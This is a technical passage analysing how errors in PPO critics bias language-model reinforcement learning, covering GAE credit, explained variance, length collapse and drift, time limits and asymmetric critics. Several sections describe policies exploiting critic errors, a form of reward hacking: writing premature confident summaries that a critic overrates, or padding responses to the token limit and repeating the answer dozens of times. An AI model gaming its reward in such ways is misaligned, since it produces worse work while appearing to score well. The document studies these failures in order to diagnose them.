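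VinePPO replaces the critic with those rollouts. For each reasoning step in a training response, it samples nine continuations (by default) from the state before the step and averages their rewards. The step's advantage is the change in this average from the state before the step to the state after it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The rest of PPO stays the same. An average of nine outcomes is noisy, but the noise has mean zero in every state, so the one-step estimate has no lasting error and the expected policy gradient is exact for any number of rollouts.

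VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, but averaging nine rollouts can only give multiples of one ninth. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, both more than 0.05 away. The high scores must therefore come mostly from states whose true value is close to 0 or 1, where all nine rollouts tend to agree. The critic's 65% comes from the same mixture of states, so it probably overstates the critic's accuracy on states where the outcome is uncertain.

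Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both datasets they tried. Its training iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time on the larger model and one third on the smaller. Since the two methods differed only in their value estimates, the critic's errors evidently reduced PPO's performance. The comparison cannot separate the effects of bias and noise, because replacing the critic changed both.

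### Measurements from 2026

*Bringing Value Models Back* repeated the ranking test with a critic trained to convergence on a frozen policy. Even under these favorable conditions, the critic did only slightly better than guessing.

| Candidate continuations | Critic picks the best | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 12.5% |

The same work tested critics on problems unlike those they had trained on. The standard critic's mean squared error rose from 0.067 to 0.131 on somewhat easier mathematics problems, but fell to 0.052 on harder competition problems and 0.058 on science questions. One possible reason for the lower errors is that when a policy nearly always fails, its values are close to zero and easy to predict. A low average error can therefore mean that the states have easily predicted values, not that the critic is good.

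Critics also improve more slowly than they appear to. In the experiment of Bai and colleagues, the critic on mathematics problems was as accurate as a constant prediction by step 30, but the policy's accuracy during training fell behind GRPO's from about step 50. On problems with Python, where one response contains several decisions, the critic explained about 10% of the variance in outcomes at step 50 and 40% at step 200. The policy caught up with GRPO over the same period and later overtook it.

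### How explained variance hides a wrong critic

Most training programs report the critic's quality as explained variance:

1 − Var(target − V-hat) / Var(target)

A value of 1 means a perfect fit to the targets, 0 means no better than a constant, and negative values mean worse. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured 0.7 to 0.9 for their PPO critics and took this as a sign that the critics were well trained. But critics from the same experiments performed close to chance when ranking five possible next steps.

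A critic can have high explained variance just by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 for every token on the easy problems and 0.05 on the hard ones leaves a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 out of a total of 0.25, so its explained variance is 0.81. But its prediction never changes within a response, so every residual before the last is zero and the critic does nothing to show which tokens helped. Bai and colleagues note that the training loss also falls when the critic learns a prompt's difficulty, even if it gives successful and failed responses the same value.

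A critic can score well against bootstrapped targets even if its predictions are unrelated to the rewards. Suppose the policy solves each prompt half the time, and the critic arbitrarily predicts 0.25 for half of the prompts and 0.75 for the others, with the same value at every token of a response. Its explained variance against the actual rewards is −0.25. Against targets computed with lambda = 0.99, it is 0.76 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.95 for responses of 5,000, because the target for most tokens is almost entirely the critic's own earlier prediction.

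Qi and colleagues found that with targets at lambda = 0.99, explained variance climbed quickly towards 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. When they trained the critic on the final reward instead, explained variance became more plausible, and training was steadier and faster. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier found the same gap in robot critics, which fit their bootstrapped targets well but had a 50% error in true value.

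Constant errors also don't affect the formula, since adding 0.3 to every prediction does not change the variance of the difference, although such an offset can bias the update when episodes end. Ranking tests can miss errors too. Bai and colleagues note that correct ordering does not establish that the values are right, which matters because GAE adds and subtracts the values themselves. A critic that turns true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 ranks them perfectly but makes every difference four times too large.

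### Optimistic errors fade, pessimistic ones can last

Training has one built-in mechanism for correcting critic errors, and it works better for overestimates than for underestimates. If the critic overrates a state, actions that lead there receive extra credit, so the policy takes them more often. The outcomes observed on these extra visits pull the prediction down. If the critic underrates a state, the policy learns to avoid it, so training never produces the outcomes that would correct the prediction.

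Suppose each batch has 1,000 episodes, and two actions start out equally likely. One leads to a state the critic overrates, so its probability rises to 0.9. The next batch then contains about 900 outcomes from that state, enough to estimate its value to within about 0.02. The other leads to a state the critic underrates, so its probability falls to 0.001. Each batch now contains about one outcome from that state, and a single 0 or 1 barely changes the critic's estimate.

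Jerker Denrell and James March described this pattern in organizations in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Learners who repeat what went well and drop what went badly keep sampling the options they overrate, so they discover those mistakes. But they stop sampling options that had an unlucky start, so they don't discover that they underrate them. In an actor-critic method, this can happen without bad luck, because the critic can be pessimistic about a state for any of the reasons above.

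Correcting the critic does not immediately undo what the policy learned from the error. Suppose an action's probability has fallen to 0.01, and the critic then becomes exact. If PPO raises the probability by 20% per batch, the point at which its usual clipping stops rewarding further change, the action needs about 22 batches to get back to 0.5. The same delay applies to a good action that the critic used to underrate and to an action that the policy neglected because the critic overrated another.

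Optimistic errors fade as expected only under conditions that large models often fail to meet. One is that visits to a state correct the critic's prediction for that state in particular. In long text the same prefix rarely occurs twice, so a critic learns about a state only through others that look similar to it. If an overrated state shares its prediction with a better one, visits to the overrated state lower both predictions. The optimism shrinks, but the pessimism about the better state grows by the same amount. In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.1, the difference between the two errors, which biases the update, stays at 0.8. Pessimistic errors need not be permanent either, because the prediction for an avoided state may recover as the policy keeps visiting similar states.

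A changing policy also weakens the mechanism. Outcomes from earlier batches reflect what an older policy would have achieved from a state. If the policy has since become worse at handling that state, the old outcomes keep the critic's prediction too high, and the error settles at the d/f level no matter how often the agent visits. If the agent avoids a state, the prediction can instead be too low, because the policy can get better at handling that state by practicing on similar ones, without any new outcomes from the state itself to correct the critic.

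Bootstrapped targets consist mostly of the critic's own estimates. At lambda = 0.95, if the critic overrates every state in a branch by the same amount, refitting it on unlimited data from that branch still leaves 99.4% of the error in place 100 tokens before the end. Thousands of visits to the branch within one batch therefore barely correct the values of its early states. Correcting them takes many refits, and the hidden reward continues to favour the branch during each one.

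The rollout measurements of Kazemnejad and colleagues show that critics' optimism survives in practice. They sampled states from the policy's own responses, and the critic rated many hopeless ones as promising even though the policy was visiting them. Pessimism is harder to observe this way, because the policy's responses contain few of the states it has learned to avoid.

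## Why can a wrong critic teach an agent to stop too early or run on too long?

A critic error that is the same in every unfinished state is harmless in a task of fixed length, because it adds the same amount to each action's credit. But in many tasks, actions affect when the episode ends. A walking robot can fall over, and a language model can produce the token that closes its response. The critic's error is zero after the end, so a constant error before it changes the credit for continuing relative to the credit for ending.

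### A constant error rewards or penalizes continuing

Suppose gamma is 1 and the critic's error is c in every unfinished state. If the agent stops now, it enters no more unfinished states and collects none of the hidden reward in B. If it continues, it passes through K unfinished states before it ends. An error that lasts K steps has a total weight of 1 − lambda^K, so the hidden reward adds up to

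c (1 − lambda^K)

An optimistic critic (c above zero) thus adds credit for prolonging the episode, and a pessimistic one adds credit for ending it.

For example, suppose a language model can finish its response now or after 100 more tokens, with a 50% chance of being right either way. The critic predicts 0.2 for all unfinished text, so its error c is −0.3. At lambda = 0.95, the average advantage estimate for continuing is lower than for stopping by 0.3 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 0.30, although the two choices are equally good.

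As in the A/B example, the correction comes too late to have much effect. Stopping gives an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 immediately, while continuing gives the same +0.3 only at the end, where GAE multiplies it by 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

| Extra tokens K | lambda = 0.95 | lambda = 0.99 | lambda = 0.999 | lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.015 | −0.003 | −0.0003 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.003 | 0 |
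| 100 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0 |

The entries are the credit for continuing minus the credit for stopping. With a critic that predicts 0.8 instead of 0.2, every sign flips.

The penalty can outweigh a real benefit. Suppose the model uses 100 extra tokens to check its work, which raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, while the critic still predicts 0.2. Continuing is better than stopping by 0.2, but it gets 0.30 less credit at lambda = 0.95 and 0.12 less at lambda = 0.99. At lambda = 0.999, continuing correctly gets 0.15 more credit.

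The strength of the push also depends on how many more tokens the policy usually generates. If it ends the response with probability h at each later token, the average hidden credit for continuing is c(1 − lambda)/(1 − lambda(1 − h)). At lambda = 0.95, this is 0.84c when 100 more tokens are typical and 0.34c when 10 are typical, so the push from a pessimistic critic weakens as responses shorten. The push from an optimistic critic grows as responses lengthen. At lambda = 0.99, the credit rises from 0.50c when 100 more tokens are typical to 0.91c when 1,000 are. Refitting the critic can stop this growth, but only if it corrects the predictions faster than the policy changes.

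### The same bias in learned rewards

A constant hidden reward acts like the survival bonus or per-step penalty that designers sometimes add on purpose. The same problem arises with learned rewards in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour the discriminator takes for the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these methods implicitly give zero reward after the episode ends. One common reward formula is always positive, so the agent gains by looping near the expert's path without finishing the task. Another is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

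In a task with two ordinary states and a goal, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back once from the second state and repeat the first move. At a discount of 0.99, this detour earns less than the expert's path only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator would make the first reward about 63% of the second, so the detour would earn more. One remedy is to learn a reward for the terminal state too, so that the discriminator can take into account whether the expert ends the episode.

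*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls running on too long survival bias and stopping too early termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for both with two small environments in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending does badly in the first and well in the second. Either bias can make an algorithm look better than it is when the task rewards the behaviour the bias favours.

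A learned reward of this kind biases the policy at every lambda, but the hidden reward from a critic disappears at lambda = 1 if every episode runs to its end.

### A collapse in response length at ByteDance

The best-documented case in language models comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), in which Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of long reasoning before an answer. A rule-based checker then scored only the final answer, giving +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Gamma was 1, lambda was 0.95 for both the policy and the critic, and nothing penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point.

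The critic was initialized from a reward model, a common practice in training from human feedback. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and its training covers only the score at the final token. That training doesn't make its scores for unfinished text reliable, and in practice it gave lower scores the earlier the text was cut off.

As soon as training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The checker ignores the reasoning, so it was unlikely to favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the advantages were responsible and plotted the average advantage at each token position. Earlier tokens had larger advantages.

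Before updating the policy, they pretrained the critic on the actual outcomes of responses sampled from the frozen policy. They also used separate lambdas, with 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% on AIME, but the 5.6% comes from runs limited to about 8,000 tokens and the 49.0% from runs limited to 16,000. GRPO scored 38.9% at the longer limit. At the shorter limit, the full method reached 41.9% and GRPO 35.8%. The ablations also used the shorter limit. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces consists of programming-contest problems.

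| Training at 8,000 tokens | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, lambda 0.95 for both | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| Pretrained critic, lambdas not separated | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Pretrained, critic 1, policy 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Pretrained, critic 1, policy 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Pretrained, critic 1, policy 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Pretrained, critic 1, policy 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

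It is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the gain, because the table has no run with separate lambdas but without pretraining. The run without separate lambdas also has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with lambda = 1 for both networks, which suggests that it used 1 throughout. If so, no run used a pretrained critic with 0.95 in its targets. The later *VAPO* system kept the lambdas separate and still scored only 11% without pretraining, so the starting critic seems to matter most.

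Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps. During pretraining, the critic's loss fell fast and then slowly. The researchers interpret this as the critic first finding the right range of values and then learning which tokens help, and they credit the slow stage with much of the final gain.

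### Why larger advantages for early tokens do not explain shorter responses

Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way GAE adds up residuals. The reward model's scores rise as the text becomes more complete, so nearly every token gets a positive residual. Early tokens have more of these residuals ahead of them, so GAE gives them larger advantages. The policy therefore "favours" early tokens and writes shorter responses.

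The second step does not follow, because the update at each position compares the tokens that the policy might have written there. A bias that depends only on position is the same for all of those tokens, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average. Taken alone, a positive residual on every token would even favour longer responses, because they have more tokens.

The formula for B suggests a different explanation, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. Suppose the true value is 0.5 throughout a 2,000-token response, and the critic's prediction climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5. Each token then has a residual of +0.0002, which accumulates to a credit of about +0.004 at lambda = 0.95. Halfway through, the prediction is 0.3. Stopping there with an answer that is right half the time gets an average credit of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. That is 50 times the credit for continuing, because stopping is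 credited with the critic's entire underestimate at that point.

A real model usually has to write out an answer before it can stop, so a constant critic error does less to shorten responses than the simplest account suggests. With an error of −0.3 and lambda = 0.95, the advantage estimate for a finish that takes 20 tokens is 0.11 higher than for a much longer continuation, but for a finish that takes 100 tokens the gap is only 0.002. A constant error could therefore shorten responses only through choices close to the end. A reward model's errors are not constant, however, and if it scores text that looks nearly complete above exploratory text, beginning the final answer raises the prediction within a few tokens. With predictions of 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for further reasoning, the advantage estimate for starting the answer is about 0.2 higher, even if the answer takes 100 tokens to write.

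Training with the original, unpretrained critic but setting the policy's lambda to 1 would separate the two explanations. Early tokens would still get the larger advantages, because the critic's low early predictions are still subtracted from the return, but the hidden credit for finishing would be zero. Responses should still shorten if the pattern across positions causes the collapse, but not if the hidden credit does, apart from the side effects of large offsets on PPO's clipping. Yuan and colleagues report no such run. Their runs at lambda = 1 all seem to have used a pretrained critic, which no longer had this error.

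### Does an arbitrary critic leave the gradient unbiased?

Using an arbitrary value function in GAE can bias the policy gradient, although Yuan and colleagues justify separate lambdas by arguing that it doesn't. Their derivation writes the advantage as a weighted average of k-step returns minus the critic's prediction for the current state, then correctly drops that prediction because it is a baseline. But every k-step return that stops before the end of the response also contains the critic's prediction for the state where it stops, and those predictions remain in the final line.

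Suppose a critic predicts 0.2 for all unfinished text, and the agent would receive a reward of 0.5 whether it stops now or continues for 100 more tokens. Both choices should be valued at 0.5. But the weighted average in generalized advantage estimation is 0.5 for stopping and 0.2 × 0.994 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.202 for continuing, so training favors stopping.

B depends only on the critic's final errors, not on the lambda used to train it. Using different lambdas for the actor and critic therefore does not itself cause bias, and it reduces the bias if Monte Carlo targets make the critic more accurate.

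### Length can drift in either direction

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, studied a related case in which the critic's error enters directly through the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on mathematics problems graded by a checker, then froze the critic and used its score for the last token as the only reward. Lambda was 1, so no critic error entered through bootstrapping. The critic's errors depended on response length. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower (correlation −0.43).

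With the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. The gap between the reward and the model's true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Li and colleagues then subtracted a correction for length from the score and varied its strength. They measured that strength by comparing how much the correction varied among responses to the same problem with the score gap between right and wrong responses.

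| Strength of the correction | Change in length | Best AIME 2026 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

These runs had unequal amounts of training, from 87 to 257 steps, but the direction of the length changes is clear. Correcting too little made the model write less, and correcting more made it write until it hit the 5,120-token limit. By the end of the last run, 97% of responses were cut off, and the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about 2. That run's best score was still higher than the 25.0% that PPO reached with the real checker, so the critic's score contained useful information as well as the length error.

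Turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward stopped the drift. Once a response is above the threshold, a higher score adds no reward. The average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value over more than 300 steps.

### When the clock ends the episode

Training programs often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes termination, where something in the task ends the episode, from truncation, where a time limit ends it. After a termination, the value of what follows is zero. After a truncation, the agent could have continued, so the program should use the critic's estimate for the last state in place of the missing rewards. Confusing the two produces the same kind of errors as a miscalibrated critic.

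Suppose a language model can finish now with a 0.3 chance of success or keep reasoning until a limit cuts it off. If the limit exists only in training, and the model would succeed 40% of the time with more time, then continuing is better. A program that treats the cutoff as an ending gives it a value of zero and teaches the model to stop too early. If the limit also applies after training, an unfinished response is worth nothing, and a program that bootstraps from a prediction of 0.4 teaches the model to keep reasoning until it is cut off.

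Setting lambda to 1 does not help in the second case, because no later term offsets the error in the prediction at the cutoff. When gamma is 1, the weights on that error and the errors before it sum to 1. A constant error c therefore adds a hidden credit of c for continuing to the cutoff, at every lambda.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) covers both time limits that are part of the task and limits used only for training. In its grid world, one goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20, each move subtracted 1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as endings always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. If the limit was part of the task, the best policy was to head for the nearest goal when it was within reach and otherwise to stay put, and the agent learned this once it could see how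 much time was left. If the limit existed only for training, the best policy was to head for the more rewarding goal, and the agent learned this once it bootstrapped at the cutoff.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) changed GAE in PPO to bootstrap from the last state whenever an episode ended at the time limit. On simulated hopping and walking robots, training episodes lasted 300 steps and test episodes up to a million, and the modified version clearly outperformed ordinary PPO. In one run with training episodes of only 200 steps, the hopping robot learned to keep going for at least a million. When the 300-step limit was part of the task and the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which helps only if the episode ends there. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits,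 especially for the simulated robots that reach the limit most often.

In a task that pays a positive reward at every step, treating a time limit as a true ending also makes the critic underestimate future reward, because its targets leave out everything the agent would have earned after the limit. A robot that falls then loses less credit than it should.

Pardo and colleagues add that bootstrapping at a cutoff needs reliable predictions, and therefore enough experience of the states beyond the cutoff. Li and colleagues' experiments with shorter limits show how much this matters. They scored unfinished responses with the frozen critic, which is equivalent to bootstrapping at the cutoff when gamma = lambda = 1. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses in each batch were unfinished, but the average reward was only 0.014 above the true success rate. The model did slightly better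 in validation than one trained with the checker under the same limit (47.6% against 46.6%). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished, and the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the success rate from the first step. The success rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy when the model had room for longer reasoning fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

A cutoff can also change what a model learns even when the critic makes no errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off some 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses at the start of training. Overall accuracy rose from the beginning, but accuracy on finished responses dropped sharply during the first 100 steps. The early gains therefore came from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. The developers tried several ways of excluding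 truncated responses from the advantages, and with one of them, accuracy on finished responses kept rising.

In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) cut responses off to save time. They generate 8,000 tokens, update the policy on what they have, and resume the unfinished responses in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens. They assume the value just after the cut equals the value just before it, so the last residual is zero and the critic's latest prediction replaces the unknown outcome. The critic trains only on finished responses, with their actual rewards as targets.

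Fan and colleagues used a lambda of 0.95, so how they handle the cut affects little more than the last hundred tokens before it. The advantage estimates for earlier tokens depend on the critic's predictions with or without a cut. They suggest leaving the newest tokens out of the policy's update. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 62% on AIME 2024, about the same as *VAPO*, in 60% less time. Its responses grew, shrank and grew again, ending up longer than those of ordinary PPO. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better reasoning, but an optimistic critic would also lengthen responses, and they did not compare the critic's predictions for unfinished text with the eventual outcomes.

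## Which states does a wrong critic teach an agent to seek or avoid?

A critic error that varies from state to state changes which states the agent visits during an episode. Whenever lambda is below 1, the hidden reward in B trains the policy to seek states the critic overrates and avoid those it underrates.

### States that resemble good ones

A critic estimates the value of a new state from similar states in its training data. If most text that gives a final answer comes from sound solutions, the critic learns to assign such text a high value, and it may do so even when the preceding reasoning is wrong. Similarly, a chess critic could overvalue the position of a player who is a queen ahead but about to be mated.

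Suppose a language model is partway through a problem. If it keeps working, which takes many more tokens, it succeeds 60% of the time, and the critic values this path correctly. If it instead writes a confident summary immediately, it succeeds 20% of the time. Summaries that follow finished work succeed 90% of the time. The critic cannot distinguish these from premature summaries, so it predicts the average of the two success rates, weighted by how often each kind of summary occurs. If 10% of summaries are premature, it predicts 0.83 for both.

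At lambda = 0, the premature summary then gets 0.23 more credit than carrying on, although it is worse by 0.4. The policy writes more premature summaries, and their failures enter the critic's training data and lower its prediction. Once 43% of summaries are premature, the prediction reaches 0.6 and the two choices get equal credit, so the policy keeps writing premature summaries at that rate. The critic now underrates sound summaries by 0.3.

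The real outcome has more weight in the credit when lambda is higher or the summary is shorter. With 100 tokens between the start of the summary and the grading, the policy still settles at writing premature summaries about 43% of the time for lambda = 0.95, but about 10% for lambda = 0.99. With only 20 tokens, the rate for lambda = 0.95 is about 11%. The habit disappears completely if lambda is 1 or if the critic learns to separate the two kinds of summary. In the latter case, the critic's prediction for premature summaries falls to 0.2, and the credit for writing them becomes negative.

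Few cases of this pattern are documented, but there is good evidence that critics make the mistake it requires. The critics that rated hopeless partial solutions as promising came from PPO runs that Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned extensively, including lambda, so careless settings are an unlikely cause. *Bringing Value Models Back* describes in detail one response to a problem about finding where two curves have parallel tangents. The policy started correctly, then dismissed a valid solution. At that step, a critic that wrote out its reasoning lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1, while the standard critic's estimates were misleading. This is one example, chosen to show the advantage of the paper's own method.

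There is much less evidence that a policy then moves towards the overrated states. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues used a frozen critic's score as the reward, and response length drifted along with the critic's errors. Because the score was the whole reward, it would have influenced the policy at any lambda, and the critic was never refit to correct its errors. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a language-model critic, but not that GAE causes it to. A direct test would train two copies of a policy with the same starting critic, one at lambda = 0.95 and one at lambda = 1, and use rollouts to check whether the overrated states become more common only at lambda = 0.95.

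*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that critics resist reward hacking because their estimates act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation. But when lambda is below 1, an inexact critic can change the objective, because its errors act as a hidden reward. The paper's comparison with process reward models, which score each reasoning step, is still partly right. Those models usually stay fixed during training, whereas a critic keeps learning from real outcomes, so the policy can exploit a given critic error only until further training corrects it.

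### Wrong turns from which the policy can recover

A critic can also underrate a state, and a partial solution that contains a mistake is a likely example. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model trained without a critic, argues that even a perfect critic could discourage useful mistakes. It considers a partial solution with two possible next steps, one that leads directly to the correct answer and one that contains errors. A perfect critic would value the first step more highly, so training would penalize the second. But the wrong step lets the model practise noticing and repairing a mistake. If only the final answer counts, a response that goes wrong and recovers earns full credit, and the model can learn to work by trial and error.

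Kimi Team presented this as a hypothesis and also said that leaving out the critic made training much more efficient. The report has no comparison with a run that used a critic.

The argument is partly right, as an example with exact values shows. Suppose the policy takes the right step half the time and then succeeds 90% of the time. After the wrong step, it detects the error 30% of the time and then also succeeds 90% of the time. If it doesn't detect the error, it fails. The value after the wrong step is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the value before the choice is 0.585. The table compares an exact critic at lambda = 0 with a critic-free method that gives every token the response's reward minus the average reward for the problem.

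| Choice | Credit with an exact critic | Critic-free credit if the answer is right | Critic-free credit if the answer is wrong | Average critic-free credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the wrong step | −0.315 | +0.415 | −0.585 | −0.315 |
| Noticing the error | +0.63 | +0.415 | −0.585 | +0.315 |
| Missing the error | −0.27 | cannot happen | −0.585 | −0.585 |

Both methods penalize the wrong step by the same amount on average. The critic-free method rewards it in the 27% of cases where the policy recovers, as Kimi Team says, but penalizes it more heavily in the other 73%. Both methods also reward noticing the error by 0.9 more than missing it.

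Kimi Team's update subtracts the average reward of several responses to the same problem, including the response being graded. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a study of critics for language models, shows that including that response only shrinks the credit by a constant factor. The update also has a term that keeps the policy close to its previous version, but this term does not depend on whether a step was a mistake.

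An agent that makes fewer mistakes still gets less practice at recovering from them. If the policy's rate of wrong steps falls from 50% to 5%, it gets a tenth as many chances to learn to recover, a skill it may need on harder problems where mistakes are unavoidable. Kimi Team say their goal was better problem-solving on new problems, not just high training accuracy. However, any method that raises the training reward reduces mistakes, with or without a critic. A critic might only reduce them sooner, because its estimates are less noisy.

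The Kimi k1.5 training also discouraged detours through a length term in the reward, which Kimi Team added because responses grew much longer during training. Among correct responses to the same problem, the term ranges from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest, multiplied by a weight. A response that goes wrong and recovers is usually longer than one that goes straight to the answer, so it gets a lower reward.

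Suppose training has raised the rate at which the policy notices its errors from 30% to 80%. The value after the wrong step is now 0.72, but the critic still predicts 0.27. This error of −0.45 harms the earlier choices that lead to the state. It does no lasting harm to the policy's choices in the state itself, because there the prediction acts as a baseline, and the policy still learns to look for the mistake.

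Suppose the model can choose an ambitious method that begins with this wrong turn, or a safe guess that succeeds half the time. The ambitious method is better by 0.22, but the critic's predictions put it behind by 0.23. If the critic's predictions become correct K tokens later, when the policy has either repaired the mistake or failed to, the ambitious method's lead in credit is

0.45 lambda^K − 0.23

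This is negative from K = 14 onward at lambda = 0.95 and from K = 67 onward at lambda = 0.99. Training therefore tolerates mistakes that the policy repairs quickly and discourages methods whose mistakes take longer to repair, even when those methods succeed more often.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used rollouts to check critics and found some that rated promising states as hopeless. No one has tested whether this error drives language models away from methods that need backtracking. If it does, the avoidance could last because the policy would collect too little experience of those methods to correct the critic (the hot stove effect), unless the policy still recovers from similar mistakes elsewhere.

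### Information that the critic already has

In many tasks the agent observes only part of its environment. A robot's camera can't see through walls, for instance. The policy must then act on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and often it must first gather information. But during training in a simulator the full hidden state is available, and designers often give it to the critic. The finished agent doesn't need the hidden state because it runs without its critic. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, say that many recent successes have benefited greatly from giving the critic extra information, citing work that includes drone racing and the control of fusion plasmas.

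A critic that receives only the hidden state has no information about what the agent has learned. The agent can learn something without the hidden state changing, so the critic can give the same value before and after.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door at random, which succeeds half the time, or it can first look behind a door, for a reward of -0.1, and then always open the right one. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, and gamma is 1, so the expected return is 0.9 for looking first and 0.5 for guessing. The critic receives the location of the prize but not whether the agent has looked, so it predicts the same value v before and after the agent looks.

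If the policy looks with probability p, every episode visits this state once before the choice, with an average return of 0.5 + 0.4p. A fraction p of episodes visits it again after looking, with a return of 1. A critic fitted to the observed returns predicts the average over all these visits:

v = (0.5 + 1.4p) / (1 + p)

At lambda = 0, looking gets a credit of −0.1 + v − v = −0.1, because the critic assigns the same value v before and after looking and so misses its entire benefit. Guessing gets 0.5 − v on average. Looking therefore gets less credit than guessing whenever v is below 0.6, which happens when p is below 1/8.

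The outcome depends on how often the policy looks at the start of training. If it looks half the time, v = 0.8 and looking gets 0.2 more credit than guessing, so training makes looking more common. If it looks 5% of the time, v = 0.54 and looking gets about 0.06 less credit, so training makes it rarer. As the probability p of looking falls to zero, v approaches 0.5, the correct value for an agent that never looks. The critic's average error over the states in its data also approaches zero, so neither its training loss nor more data from this policy reveals the problem.

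The problem gets worse if the critic also trains on bootstrapped one-step targets. Its prediction then settles at 0.5 + 0.4p, and looking gets less credit than not looking whenever the policy looks less than one time in four.

A higher lambda helps by passing back more of the reward that looking made possible. If the door opens K steps after the agent looks, and the critic's prediction stays at v until then, looking gets an extra credit of lambda^K (1 − v). For a policy that hardly ever looks, v is about 0.5, so looking is favored when lambda^K exceeds 0.2. This allows a delay of up to 31 steps at lambda = 0.95 and up to 160 at lambda = 0.99. At lambda = 1 the bias disappears because the policy chooses its action from its history alone. Given the history, the action is independent of the hidden state, so a prediction based on the hidden state is a valid baseline.

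### The proof and the experiments

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, identified two faults in critics that receive only the hidden state. One is that the value such a critic should predict is generally not well defined, because it would be an average over every history that could have led to the state, and histories of different lengths have no common time-independent probability distribution. A program can still average over the visits in its data, as in the door example, but that average shifts as the data change. Baisero and Amato conclude that the critic's target can keep moving indefinitely, even when the critic trains on Monte Carlo returns.

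The other fault is bias, which they prove by contradiction. Two histories can leave the agent with the same probabilities over hidden states but lead the policy to act differently. Different actions generally bring different returns, so the histories have different values. A state-only critic's average prediction depends only on the probabilities of the hidden states, so it is the same for both histories and must be wrong for at least one.

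Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic the history as well as the hidden state. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the hidden state determines how the environment will respond. They prove that the value of a history and hidden state together, averaged over the possible hidden states given that history, equals the value of the history alone, so the policy gradient stays unbiased if the critic is exact.

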